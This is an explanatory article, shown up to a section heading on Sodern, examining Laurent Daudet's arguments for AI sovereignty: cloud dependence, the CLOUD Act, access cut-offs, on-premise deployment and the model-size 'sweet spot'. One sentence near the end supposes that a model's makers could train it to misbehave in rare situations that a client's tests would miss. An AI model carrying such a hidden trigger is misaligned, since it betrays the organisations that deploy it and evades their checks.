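# Laurent Daudet's arguments for European and French AI sovereignty

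## Who is Laurent Daudet, and what has he said about AI sovereignty?

Laurent Daudet is a French physicist and entrepreneur. In 2016 he co-founded LightOn, a Paris company that sells AI software to businesses and public bodies, and he helped run it until September 2025. He is now executive director of normalesup.ai, the AI laboratory of the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris. Since 2022 he has argued that Europe depends too heavily on American cloud companies, that organisations with sensitive data should run AI on machines they control, and that Europe should build and buy more of its own technology.

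AI sovereignty is the ability of a state, or an organisation within it, to use AI without a foreign company or government being able to cut off its access, read its data or dictate terms.

### The technology in question

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best-known product of this kind. Reltgen (2026) interviewed Daudet and Clément Bénesse, a researcher at the firm Opsci AI, for *Generative AI in 2025*. Bénesse describes the basic method as stringing words together one at a time. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is measured by how many parameters it has.

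A model's size determines what hardware a user needs. Large models run on GPUs, a type of processor mostly designed by the American company Nvidia. In a common storage format, each parameter takes two bytes, so the parameters alone of a 40-billion-parameter model fill 80 gigabytes, the entire memory of one top-end Nvidia card from 2022. A model with 500 billion parameters fills a terabyte and needs more than a dozen such cards.

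Few organisations own machines like that. Most rent them from a cloud provider, a company that sells computing power and storage over the internet. The largest, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers, and all three are American. Many customers instead subscribe to a finished service and let the model's maker run it, an arrangement called software as a service (SaaS). This saves them the cost of hardware, but Daudet points out in *Generative AI and Innovation*, an article for the policy magazine The European Files, that it means sending their data to the provider's servers.

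He describes two alternatives. With private deployment, a supplier runs the model for a single customer, for instance on reserved servers at a chosen cloud provider. With on-premise deployment, the model runs on servers the customer owns or controls, and the customer has to invest in GPUs.

Neither works unless the customer can get a copy of a model. OpenAI does not release the parameters behind ChatGPT, but anyone with the hardware can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model. Daudet's examples are Llama (United States), Mistral (France), Qwen (China) and Falcon (United Arab Emirates). A French bank can run a Chinese model on its own hardware, and nobody in China can then switch it off. However, the bank had no say in how the model's makers trained it and depends on them for the next version.

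Whether that bank is "sovereign" depends on who is defining the word. In *Quelle souveraineté numérique ?*, his January 2023 reply to Daudet, the essayist and entrepreneur Philippe Lemoine began by asking what sovereignty means when applied to digital technology (Lemoine, 2023). He also asked whether it amounted to anything more than industrial policy and some regulation. Governments disagree too. At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the rapporteur Cyrielle Chatelain described French and German views of sovereignty that clash over SecNumCloud, the French state's security qualification for cloud services, which includes protection against non-European law. They differ partly over whether a provider's nationality should count.

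Daudet has not offered his own definition of AI sovereignty. In *Cloud souverain* (2022), his main text on the subject, he wrote that technological dependence calls European sovereignty into question "in all its dimensions", and he referred readers to an earlier note by the telecoms executive Thomas Reynaud for the reasons.

### From optics to language models

Daudet studied physics at the ENS and took a doctorate in applied mathematics at Marseille. OECD's *Laurent Daudet*, a biography written while he was LightOn's co-CEO, lists him as a professor of physics on full-time leave from Université Paris Cité. He specialised in the overlap between signal processing, information theory and wave physics, and had by then written or co-written more than 200 scientific publications. His interest in policy predates LightOn, and from 2012 to 2017 he co-coordinated the higher education and research working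 group at Terra Nova, a French think tank, according to the author's note in its edition of *Cloud souverain* (2022).

Daudet co-founded LightOn with Igor Carron, Florent Krzakala and Sylvain Gigan. He told Orange, the French telecoms group, that the founders had been combining acoustics and photonics, the science of light, to see whether machine learning could improve computational imaging. They ended up with a new method of calculation and a photonic processor, a device that computes with light. The trade publication ActuIA dates the processor's launch to 2020 and says that training language models was at first just one of its possible applications.

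Then OpenAI released GPT-3, which could handle tasks it hadn't been specifically trained to do. The founders concluded that such systems would affect every profession that works with text, and in Daudet's account they changed course in the summer of 2020.

LightOn's first language model was PAGnol, a French-language model that the company ran on Jean Zay, a French public research supercomputer. ActuIA dates it to 2020, but LightOn's own timeline, in *Livrer une GenAI inégalée aux entreprises*, dates it to 2021. VLM-4, a family of models in five European languages, followed in 2022, and customers could use it through an online service called Muse. In 2023 LightOn released an open-source model, Alfred-40B-0723, and the product most relevant to AI sovereignty, Paradigm, a platform that lets large organisations use LLMs on their own documents and systems.

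Daudet also told Orange about a 40-billion-parameter model, which he did not name, trained on 500 billion words from Common Crawl, a public index of web pages. He said that LightOn had not planned to sell the model, but that businesses soon asked the company to build it into their systems.

Customers buy Paradigm licences that last one or more years. LightOn (2025) reported that sales began in 2024 and that the number of corporate clients rose from four to eight between the end of July and the end of December. That is a small number for a company that comes up so often in discussions of French AI, although its clients included the aerospace group Safran and the French Space Command. LightOn also signed partnerships with Orange Business and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which supply the cloud service or the hardware while LightOn supplies the software.

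In late November 2024, LightOn's shares began trading on Euronext Growth, a Paris market for smaller companies. Reuters called LightOn Europe's first listed generative-AI company. Its interview *France's LightOn targets secure AI growth in Europe and Middle East* (Vifflin and Marchandon, 2024) contrasted LightOn with Mistral, Hugging Face and Dataiku, French start-ups that had taken money from American companies such as Google, Amazon or Nvidia.

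LightOn had mixed results in its first full year on the market. According to its *FY 2025 Results* (2026), revenue rose by 54% and sales of Paradigm licences nearly tripled, but annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of running contracts, grew less than the company had expected. LightOn had already adjusted its ARR target in December 2025, and its *Adjustment of ARR target for FY 2025* (2025) described "exploding demand" for high-end GPUs as the background to that decision. The company, whose founders had begun by designing their own processor, was now exposed to the market for processors made by other companies.

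### Leaving the company, mostly

On 27 August 2025 LightOn (2025) announced that Daudet would give up his operational roles on 1 September and chair a new Strategic Council, a group of experts advising on long-term direction. He kept his seat on the board and remained, in the company's words, "a significant long-term shareholder". He said he was returning to the academic world and would spend his time at LightOn anticipating medium- and long-term changes in the industry.

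Daudet's academic post is at his old school, the ENS, which launched normalesup.ai at the end of 2025 with him as executive director and the mathematician Gabriel Peyré as scientific director. The school's fundraising foundation counts more than 70 permanent researchers and 350 students a year in AI at the ENS (Fondation de l'ENS, 2026). The new laboratory takes in two existing bodies. ENS-PSL's *AI and Society Institute* names Daudet among the experts who supported one of them, the institute of that name, during its launch. In the foundation's report, he set the goal of a world-class centre within five years, with programmes on climate, health and society. He did not mention sovereignty there, but the foundation's president, Stéphane Israël, tied the school's AI work to "intellectual sovereignty" and European competitiveness.

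LightOn changed its leadership again on 9 July 2026. LightOn (2026) announced that Igor Carron had resigned as chairman, chief executive and director, and that the board had separated the roles of chair and chief executive. Jean-Philippe Baert, a software executive, became chief executive, and Marie de Lauzon, an independent director since the stock listing, became chair. The changes do not seem to have affected Daudet, who had kept his board seat when LightOn rearranged its management in August 2025. *LightOn remanie sa gouvernance avec Jean-Philippe Baert comme directeur général* (2026), a long article on the appointments from the financial news site ABC Bourse, does not mention him.

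### The record, in order

Daudet has not written or said a great deal on the subject in public. He also wrote the script of a graphic novel about AI, *Dream Machine* (2023), drawn by the artist Appupen, but the items that bear on sovereignty are these:

- 25 November 2022: in *Cloud souverain*, a signed essay for Terra Nova's online review La Grande Conversation, he calls for a European cloud with hardware good enough for the most powerful AI, and for a Buy European Act, a rule that public buyers should favour European suppliers.
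- About 2023: in the Orange interview, which carries no date but which Orange's *Machine learning* lists beside articles of that period, he presents Paradigm as a way to keep data private and costs predictable.
- Undated, but signed as co-CEO and so from before September 2025: in *Generative AI and Innovation* he advises most organisations to buy an AI platform from a supplier instead of building one.
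- 3 December 2024: in the Reuters interview he says that being European lets LightOn stay neutral between the Americans and the Chinese, which he thinks could help it in the Middle East.
- 3 February 2025: in two statements released by LightOn (2025), he backs OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open-source language models, and says that raw power is no longer the only path.
- February 2025: in a video for Euronext, recorded on the occasion of the AI Action Summit in Paris, he discusses LightOn's history, its stock listing and the place of AI in companies and financial markets.
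- 26 February 2026: in the interview with Reltgen for the think tank Renaissance Numérique, he says that models of 40 to 50 billion parameters cover most targeted business uses.

Daudet uses the word "sovereignty" less often than his reputation suggests. Leaving the video aside, he uses it in only two of these items, the 2022 essay and the OpenEuroLLM statements. In the summary that opens its interview with him, Orange writes that LightOn "guarantees data security and digital sovereignty", but Daudet's answers are about privacy, cost and who controls the data. He also spoke to Reltgen about privacy, in banking, healthcare and insurance.

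The thing Daudet wants Europeans to control also changes. In 2022 it is the computing hardware in European data centres, in the Orange interview it is one company's data, and by 2025 it is the models themselves. These aims are broadly compatible, but a country could achieve any one of them without the other two, so evidence for one of his arguments does not necessarily support the others.

### His commercial interest

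LightOn sells what Daudet recommends, and as a long-term shareholder he still stands to gain if customers accept his case. The company offers its platform as "On-Premise or Sovereign SaaS" and advertises itself as "Delivering Sovereign AI since 2016", though in 2016 it was working on photonic processors and it only turned to language models in 2020. When Reltgen introduced him in 2026, his ENS post came first, but he still spoke for LightOn when he answered a question about businesses with what "we've found" there.

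This has no bearing on whether he is right, but it is a reason to look for outside evidence. Some of his claims are easy to check independently. For example, anyone could have looked at European cloud providers' catalogues in November 2022 to see whether they rented out top-end GPUs.

His commercial interest matters more where he draws on his experience as a supplier. He gave Reltgen no measurements to support the figure of 40 to 50 billion parameters, and 40 billion is the size of the model he had described to Orange. His advice to buy a platform has the same weakness, since companies like his sell them, though he accepts that building one in-house can suit an organisation with many skilled engineers.

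Daudet's position was a little different in the 2022 essay, where he wrote as a customer who wanted better machines from European cloud providers. He admitted that LightOn's own models were running for its clients on an American hyperscaler, which he called "extremely efficient". A company selling independence from American technology had little to gain from saying this, so the admission is one of the more believable statements in the record.

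## Why does he think Europe depends too much on American cloud providers?

Daudet has made this argument at length only once, in *Cloud souverain*. He began by agreeing with Thomas Reynaud, chief executive of the French telecoms group Iliad, who had called for a European cloud in the same review ten days earlier. Daudet found Reynaud's diagnosis of growing dependence on American and, to some extent, Chinese providers hard to dispute. He accepted all of Reynaud's reasons but disagreed with him about hardware.

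### Reynaud's case

Reynaud (2022), in *Pour une souveraineté européenne sur le Cloud et les données*, wrote that companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and China's Alibaba supplied more than 75% of cloud services in Europe, and that their share was rising. He saw three dangers in this. Europeans were coming to rely on technology they did not make. Their data fell under foreign laws that apply outside the countries that passed them. And Europe would struggle to defend its own rules on privacy and surveillance while it depended on foreign companies.

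Daudet argued that building data centres in Europe would not end this dependence, because the real control lies in the software that makes data usable. He therefore criticised partnerships in which French companies resell American cloud software, such as Bleu (Microsoft with Orange and Capgemini) and S3NS (Google with Thales). He said these could create "an illusion of sovereignty", since they may still need American export licences. He was more critical of Gaia-X, a Franco-German cloud initiative launched in 2020, which he said had had no impact. He claimed that European providers could already meet more than 80% of customers' needs but lacked large public orders.

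Iliad owns Scaleway, one of the European providers Reynaud praised, so he was asking governments to give business to his own group. But other sources give similar market figures. Annales des Mines (2023) put the three American hyperscalers' share of the European market at 70%. In 2020 the French providers OVHcloud, Scaleway and Outscale had 4%, 0.8% and 0.3% of the European market for renting basic computing infrastructure. Lemoine put the Americans' share of the French market at 71% in 2021, with Amazon alone at 46%. *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report on a procurement bill by the senator Olivia Richard (2025), put three American companies' share of the European market at 63%.

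These figures show that dependence was large, but they cover different markets and years, so they don't settle whether Reynaud and Daudet were right that it was growing. The French state is a partial exception, since Richard reports that 70% of its new contracts go to sovereign solutions.

### What language models add

In an essay published five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Daudet wrote that Microsoft and Google were already building LLMs into their office software, where the models could analyse all the data passing through. A cloud provider that had mostly stored a company's contracts and letters would now also run a system that could read them. He expected the technology to automate office work at every level, "from the intern to the CEO".

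He thought this made everything Reynaud had listed more important. Privacy needed better rules because LLMs are good at combining information from different sources. Defence and intelligence services would want the technology. Running such models for billions of people would also take far more computing power than earlier AI had, and do correspondingly more harm to the environment. The environmental point is the weakest of these as an argument for a *European* cloud, because the same model on the same processors uses about as much electricity in Marseille as in Virginia. Reynaud's partial answer was that European governments can only set environmental standards for companies subject to their laws.

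The disagreement with Reynaud is about machines. Daudet accepted that data centres are not enough, but he insisted that computing hardware is no commodity. Almost any server can store files or run a payroll, while the most powerful LLMs needed Nvidia's best GPUs, which in 2022 meant the A100 and the new H100. According to Daudet, no European cloud provider offered these cards, though the American hyperscalers had had them for two years, "an eternity". (Two years can only be true of the A100, since the H100 dates from 2022.)

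He gave two examples. LightOn itself relied on an American hyperscaler, which he put down to the lack of these cards in Europe. The second example was BLOOM, an open-source model with 176 billion parameters, to which more than 500 researchers contributed. The French state paid the equivalent of several million euros to train it on the Jean Zay supercomputer, but the finished model was too big for French cloud providers to run. BLOOM is the more telling case because Daudet had no product at stake in it.

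Daudet did not blame the providers for stocking mid-range servers, since these met about 80% of needs and it made sense in a competitive market to offer what most customers wanted. But he thought it would be "incomprehensible" to plan a sovereign cloud the same way, because that would leave out the most advanced and valuable AI. He said the fix was technically easy because it mostly meant buying better hardware. This would cost much more, but growing demand would adjust to the prices.

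Daudet offers the least support for his claim about demand. If enough customers were willing to pay, European providers already had a commercial reason to buy the cards. Otherwise, someone else had to cover the difference, which may be why he also backed Reynaud's call for a Buy European Act.

### How dependence can do harm

Reynaud's main legal worry was the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that lets US authorities demand data from companies under American jurisdiction, wherever they store it. As Richard explains, an American judge must first issue a search warrant, and there must be reasonable grounds to think the data could be evidence of a crime. Reynaud was therefore wrong to write that the authorities could demand data without any prior procedure. However, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect foreigners' data from American cloud providers without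 a warrant. According to ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, encryption is only a partial defence because customers usually keep the keys in the cloud too.

Microsoft confirmed under oath that it can't guarantee French data will be kept from foreign authorities, as PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports. At a French Senate hearing on 10 June 2025, senators asked Anton Carniaux, the company's director of public and legal affairs in France (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025), to guarantee that citizens' data would never go to foreign authorities without France's agreement. He replied, "No, I can't guarantee that," according to the Senate report quoted in Pixel Envy's *French Data Under U.S. Firms Is Not Protected From U.S. Government Access*. Microsoft also testified that it must obey a valid American order, but that no such order had yet affected a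 European company or public body, according to ActuIA's *Sensitive Data and Cloud Act*.

The testimony is good evidence that the power exists, but it provides no evidence that anyone has used it against a French customer. Switching to a European provider does not necessarily remove the risk, because, as Richard notes, the CLOUD Act can also apply to data held by non-American companies with American customers.

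Dependence can also cost money. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 20* (2026), Michel Paulin, who chairs a French industry committee on trusted digital services, complained of unjustified price rises and the cost of leaving a supplier. The French health data platform shows how a customer gets stuck. The state chose Microsoft to host it as a two-year stopgap. According to the Sénat's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, a French alternative seemed to meet the security requirements but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. Six years after its launch, the platform was still with Microsoft, and the senators expected moving it to cost far more than using a sovereign host from the start would have.

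Sovereign hosting is expensive too, though. Richard reports that services with the SecNumCloud qualification cost 25% to 40% more than the same provider's ordinary ones. European suppliers could also exploit customers who can't leave. In *The Dependency Economy of AI*, a report for the French think tank Digital New Deal, Kopp (2026) describes a dispute involving the British supermarket chain Tesco, which runs its servers on VMware software. After the American company Broadcom bought VMware, it stopped supporting the licences that Tesco had bought outright and moved Tesco towards subscriptions. Tesco sued for at least £100 million. A British owner could have done the same as Broadcom, so the price argument is really about being unable to leave a supplier, and it would apply to a European monopoly as well.

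Events since 2022 have strengthened Daudet's case most on the risk of losing access, although he gave no example of it himself. Kopp recounts that in July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and office software for Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner linked to Russia's Rosneft, and restored them within days. Microsoft was applying EU sanctions, so in this case it was European rather than American law that took effect abroad.

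In April 2026 the American company Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, to selected organisations. The following month Philippe Latombe, the deputy chairing an inquiry into digital dependence, said that Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, had told the inquiry he had not handled Mythos himself (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026).

That restriction was a company's own decision, but in June the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Martin, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic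 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls.

This was a very clear case of a foreign government cutting off access to AI, but the remedy Daudet proposed in 2022 would not have helped. Anthropic does not release its models' parameters, so a European cloud with many H100s would have had no copy of Fable 5 to run. The episode supports his later interest in European and open models more than it supports his argument about the cloud.

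### European clouds since 2022

The shortage that Daudet complained about did not last. In September 2023 Iliad announced that Scaleway had bought 1,016 H100s, and OVHcloud announced its own A100 and H100 services that autumn. Daudet was right that fixing the shortage mostly meant buying hardware.

By 2026 the numbers were much larger. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French model maker Mistral, told Latombe's inquiry that his company, which runs clusters of servers and hosts models for its customers, needs tens of megawatts of power for training alone. At his figure of two kilowatts per GPU, twenty megawatts would supply 10,000 GPUs. The EU plans to fund far bigger sites, which it calls AI gigafactories.

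Yet the American hyperscalers' position has barely changed. Richard's figure of 63% dates from December 2025, and Buhler (2026) reports in *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google still control more than two thirds of European cloud demand. AI is only part of what customers buy from a cloud provider, so these figures are an imperfect test of whether a lack of GPUs caused the dependence. But if it had been a main cause, one would expect the arrival of GPUs to have reduced the American share more. Reynaud's explanation, that the Americans' advantage is in software, fits the figures better.

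### American chips in a European cloud

Daudet's remedy, a European cloud, would still depend on decisions made in Washington if it were built on Nvidia's best cards. To show how important these cards were, he pointed out that the United States had just restricted their export to China, as it does with military equipment. He did not address what would happen if it restricted exports to Europe.

This worry is less remote now than it may have seemed in 2022. Buhler, a former French diplomat, says that Nvidia has 90% of the world market for AI processors and that Donald Trump has repeatedly threatened to answer foreign digital rules and taxes with tariffs or limits on chip exports.

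In his January 2023 reply, Lemoine had asked whether independence meant European ownership, European software, or European graphics chips as well. He preferred a hybrid cloud to an entirely home-grown one. In the most ambitious version, customers would split their data across several providers, so that no provider held a meaningful set and only the customer could put it back together. This would make spying harder, but it would help much less with the AI Daudet had in mind, because whoever runs a model on a set of documents normally has to bring them together first.

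Kopp's objection is broader. He compared 25 national AI strategies and concluded that sovereignty in AI is "largely illusory" if it means technological independence. Even the United States relies on other countries for advanced chip manufacturing and for the machines that print the circuits. "Without independence on advanced computing, everything else is superficial," he writes. On this view, Daudet's European cloud would replace dependence on Amazon with dependence on Nvidia. Kopp recommends that governments and companies identify their dependencies, keep substitute models ready and plan how to leave each supplier.

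Mensch gave the best reply to this, though he conceded most of it. Asked what Europe could do about its digital sovereignty, he said that it obviously could not compete in AI without foreign suppliers. But he thinks of sovereignty as bargaining power, which Europe can gain by making some of its digital services and exporting a few, rather than importing them all. Cristina Caffarra, an economist with the EuroStack initiative, goes further in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* of another hearing and wants to reduce dependence at every layer, from chips to the cloud.

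Mensch sells European AI, so he gains if people accept this argument. The logic is still sound, but it helps Daudet's 2022 proposal less than it first appears. Bargaining power comes from having something the other side needs, such as the machines that chipmakers everywhere want from the Dutch company ASML. A cloud provider doesn't get that power by buying a few thousand Nvidia cards.

A narrower defence of Daudet rests on the difference between buying chips and renting cloud services. An American company can switch off a service in a day. An export ban on GPUs would stop new deliveries, but the cards already in European data centres would keep working under the control of a European company. That would give Europe some time, though perhaps not much for anyone who needs the most powerful AI. Nvidia released the H100 two years after the A100, and Daudet had called a two-year delay an eternity.

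## Does running a model on one's own servers keep control of data?

An organisation can download a model and run it on its own machines instead of waiting for a European cloud. Daudet recommended this for sensitive data while he was LightOn's co-CEO. It keeps outside companies away from the data, but the organisation usually gets a weaker model and has to run and protect it itself.

### The case for on-premise deployment

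When Orange asked what set LightOn apart from ChatGPT, Daudet first said that businesses using ChatGPT had no idea what they would owe at the end of the month, whereas LightOn sold a software licence. He added that LightOn guaranteed data would stay private, while competing tools gave clients no control over the security and governance of their data (who may use which data, and for what).

He called this control critical in banking, insurance, technology and healthcare, and added defence in his interview with Vifflin and Marchandon. The law doesn't force all organisations in these sectors to keep their data in-house. Steve Jarrett, Orange's head of AI, told the same reporters that some of his customers faced government restrictions, while others had chosen for business reasons to run models in an Orange data centre and avoid the public cloud.

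The cost argument is weaker than the privacy argument. A subscription with a fixed price per employee is as predictable as a licence, and a licence doesn't cover servers, electricity or staff. ANITI (2026), an AI institute in Toulouse, lists a very low entry cost and no maintenance among the advantages of hosted services.

### What happens to a confidential document

Suppose a lawyer at a French bank wants a hosted model to summarize a confidential merger contract. The contract travels over the internet to the provider's servers, normally encrypted. The provider then decrypts it because the model needs readable text. Provider staff with the right access could then read the contract. If the provider rents its servers, the company that owns them might be able to read it too.

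The provider sends back the summary and may keep copies of both texts in its logs. According to ANITI, customers often don't know where their data is, who has access to it or how long the provider stores it. The bank can negotiate a promise of immediate deletion, but it has little means of checking. A court can demand whatever the provider has kept, and under the CLOUD Act an American court can do so if the provider is American. The provider can also close the bank's account or retire the model.

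With on-premise deployment, the contract goes from the lawyer's laptop to a server in the bank's building. The model is a file of numbers and can't by itself send anything to the company that made it. The summary and the logs stay on the bank's disks for as long as the bank likes. Outsiders can read them only if they break in or if the bank gives a supplier remote access for maintenance. Nobody can switch off the model from abroad, although the supplier of the software around it could refuse to renew the licence.

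Private deployment on reserved servers, such as Orange's, protects the bank less, because the data centre's operator still controls the machines and could shut them down. The bank does, however, choose which company and which country's courts it is exposed to.

None of this protects the contract from the bank's own employees. Business platforms often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search engine finds relevant passages in the company's files and passes them to the model with the question. If the search covers every file, a trainee may be able to find out about upcoming mergers by asking the model. Daudet therefore wrote that a platform needs role-based access control, so that it retrieves only what each user's job entitles them to see. A bank that runs its own system is responsible for setting these permissions correctly.

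### The "sweet spot"

The case for on-premise deployment depends on whether customers can download and afford to run models that are good enough. Daudet told Reltgen that most business needs don't require 500 billion parameters, and that a "sweet spot" of around 40 to 50 billion covers most targeted uses. Bénesse agreed there was a trade-off. He said the largest models need extremely powerful infrastructure, while models that are too small can't handle some complex tasks.

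The memory needed to run a model is its number of parameters times the bytes used for each one. Users can shrink a model by storing each parameter in half a byte instead of the usual two, a technique called quantization. Each parameter can then take only 16 different values, which makes the model somewhat less accurate.

The table applies this to the model size Daudet favors, to BLOOM, which French cloud providers couldn't run in 2022, to a model with the 500 billion parameters he considers unnecessary, and to Kimi K3. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026).

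| Parameters | Memory at two bytes | 80 GB cards needed | Memory at half a byte | 80 GB cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50 billion | 80 to 100 GB | about 2 | 20 to 25 GB | 1 |
| 176 billion (BLOOM) | 352 GB | 5 | 88 GB | 2 |
| 500 billion | 1,000 GB | 13 | 250 GB | 4 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5,600 GB | 70 | 1,400 GB | 18 |

These are minimums, because a running model also stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. A typical model with around 30 billion parameters has 64 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token. A contract of 30,000 tokens then takes up nearly 8 GB, and ten employees working on such contracts at once need nearly 80 GB, which requires an extra card. Daudet made the same point without numbers when he warned that many simultaneous queries can require a large infrastructure, and that a badly sized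 one will be too slow or too expensive.

Even so, a medium-sized company can run a model in the sweet spot. LightOn (2025) announced in November that its platform could run on as few as two of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 cards. This is the company's own claim, but it is consistent with the cards' memory. Two cards have 192 GB in total, and a 50-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 100 GB, which leaves about 90 GB free.

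Daudet said that developers can make such models by distillation. They give a large "teacher" model many questions and record its answers, often with the reasoning that led to them. They train a smaller "student" model to produce similar outputs. The student can learn skills that would be hard for it to learn from ordinary text.

In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compiled results that show how much distillation can help. Qwen2.5 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. A version that DeepSeek, another Chinese company, distilled from its own much larger R1 model scored 62%. The distilled version had the same number of parameters as the original Qwen model, so it needed no more memory to store them.

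Distillation complicates the case for sovereignty because a European company that relies on distilled models still depends on whoever trains the large teacher models. In this example, both the teacher and the original student were Chinese.

Daudet also said that distillation transfers a large model's abilities with less energy. That is often true, but PEReN, a French government unit that analyses digital technology, found that a model's parameter count is not a direct measure of its energy use. One reason is that many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token.

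### How small models compare with the strongest

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a single gaming GPU matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

The gap is narrower for open-weight models of any size. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a longer lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity skills. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

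The best open-weight models are far bigger, so these figures are of little use in assessing Daudet's sweet spot. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, capable of many of the same coding and agent tasks as closed models. A bank could run Kimi K3 itself, but it would need at least 18 of the cards in the table.

Tests on business tasks are more relevant. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), Laskar, Singh and colleagues built 500 customer-service scenarios from procedures they found in real calls. Each model had to follow a company's rules, use the right software tools and deal with a simulated customer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 45.0% of the scenarios on average, while Qwen3.5-9B, the best open-weight model under 20 billion parameters, passed 21.6%. Qwen3.5-9B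 still beat three of the smaller closed models, including GPT-5 mini, which passed 13.6%.

The exact pass rates aren't very reliable, since the five AI judges that marked the conversations gave GPT-5.4 rates from 34% to 59%. But all five ranked it first. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) also found that the leading closed models did better. They succeeded more often than Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B on 729 office-software tasks, though those two cost roughly a tenth as much per task.

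The gap can be much larger on specialised technical work. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) tested whether AI agents could read and edit the parameters of other models, which few businesses need to do. Qwen3.8-27B scored 7.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 51.0. Two of the smallest closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, scored 8.9 and 6.8, so Qwen's low score is probably due more to its size than to its being open.

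None of these small models falls in Daudet's range of 40 to 50 billion parameters, and one of that size might do better. Laskar and colleagues also tested the models without extra training for the task, whereas a company can adapt an open-weight model to its own procedures. But customer service with fixed rules is a very "targeted" business use, and even GPT-5.4 failed more than half of the customer service scenarios. Daudet's claim is more plausible for searching, summarising and drafting, where a person reads the result, than for agents that carry out a procedure by themselves.

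### If larger models keep improving

In the same interview, Daudet rejected the idea that AI progress was about to stall. He said that larger models and longer training runs still brought gains, and that developers were now also using more computing power after training, with agents making dozens or even hundreds of calls to a model for one task.

This is consistent with the sweet spot as long as a company's needs stay the same. A model that summarises contracts well enough today will still do so in two years, and distillation will bring some of the larger models' progress to smaller ones.

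But companies may want more from AI as it improves. Daudet himself wrote, while still co-CEO, that agents would probably become predominant. Small differences in reliability matter far more for agents. If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets 99% of steps right will finish 37% of the time, and one that gets 98% right will finish only 13% of the time. Real agents can catch some of their mistakes, so the difference is usually smaller. Still, a company that wants agents has a stronger reason to pay for the best model.

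Even the best models can't yet do a lot of valuable work reliably. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 210 tasks in a simulated food delivery company, such as finding fraudulent accounts and dividing up a bonus budget. The strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of them. If larger models learn to do this kind of work first, companies that limit themselves to models of up to 50 billion parameters will have to wait for it. The sweet spot is therefore better read as a description of what businesses were using AI for in 2025 than as a lasting rule about size.

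### What the client takes on

A client with its own servers has to install security updates, manage passwords and keep backups, which a hosting provider would otherwise do. A hospital with a small IT team may well be easier to break into than a large cloud company. Disconnecting the system from the internet helps, but it makes updates slower. The client also has to replace the model when a better one comes out, though it can test the new one first.

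The hardware costs the same whether or not anyone is using it. Office hours make up about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, and a cloud provider can rent its GPUs to other customers the rest of the time. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimated that buying hardware pays for itself within a few months for small models, two years for medium ones and five years for large ones. It concluded that this mainly suits organisations that process at least 50 million tokens a month or have strict rules about where data must stay. A company with 450 employees would reach that volume if each used about 5,000 tokens, or a few thousand words, every working day.

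Skilled staff are harder to budget for. Daudet called turning a raw model into a working business application "a monumental challenge" as part of his argument for buying a platform. Yet LightOn's *Private & Sovereign Generative AI* advertises deployment "in 43 Minutes on Your Servers". Both claims can be true if the 43 minutes cover only installation, but a buyer should still plan for the work Daudet described.

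LightOn no longer relies on clients having their own servers. In June 2026 it launched a hosted service to make its technology simpler to integrate (LightOn, 2026), and in October it offered a new platform on Scaleway's cloud, according to a list of announcements from Euronext (2026). These products suggest that some customers want a French supplier but don't want to run the servers themselves. They are not evidence of Daudet's own views, because he had left his operational roles by the time they launched.

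On-premise deployment also leaves the client dependent on foreign technology. LightOn (2024) offered its platform on servers from the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise with Nvidia GPUs, and said it worked with all open-source language models, wherever they came from. The makers of an American or Chinese model chose which subjects it avoids, and they could have trained it to misbehave in rare situations that a client's tests would miss. Such misbehavior would matter more if the client lets the model send emails or run code.

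By 2026 Daudet was putting less emphasis on technology. He told Reltgen that companies "need guidance above all else", and that someone has to study how employees work to find out what is worth automating. This advice is sensible, but it applies equally to a company that uses ChatGPT. He also described LightOn's business as primarily consulting, though he had told Orange that it was based on software licences.

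### An example: Sodern

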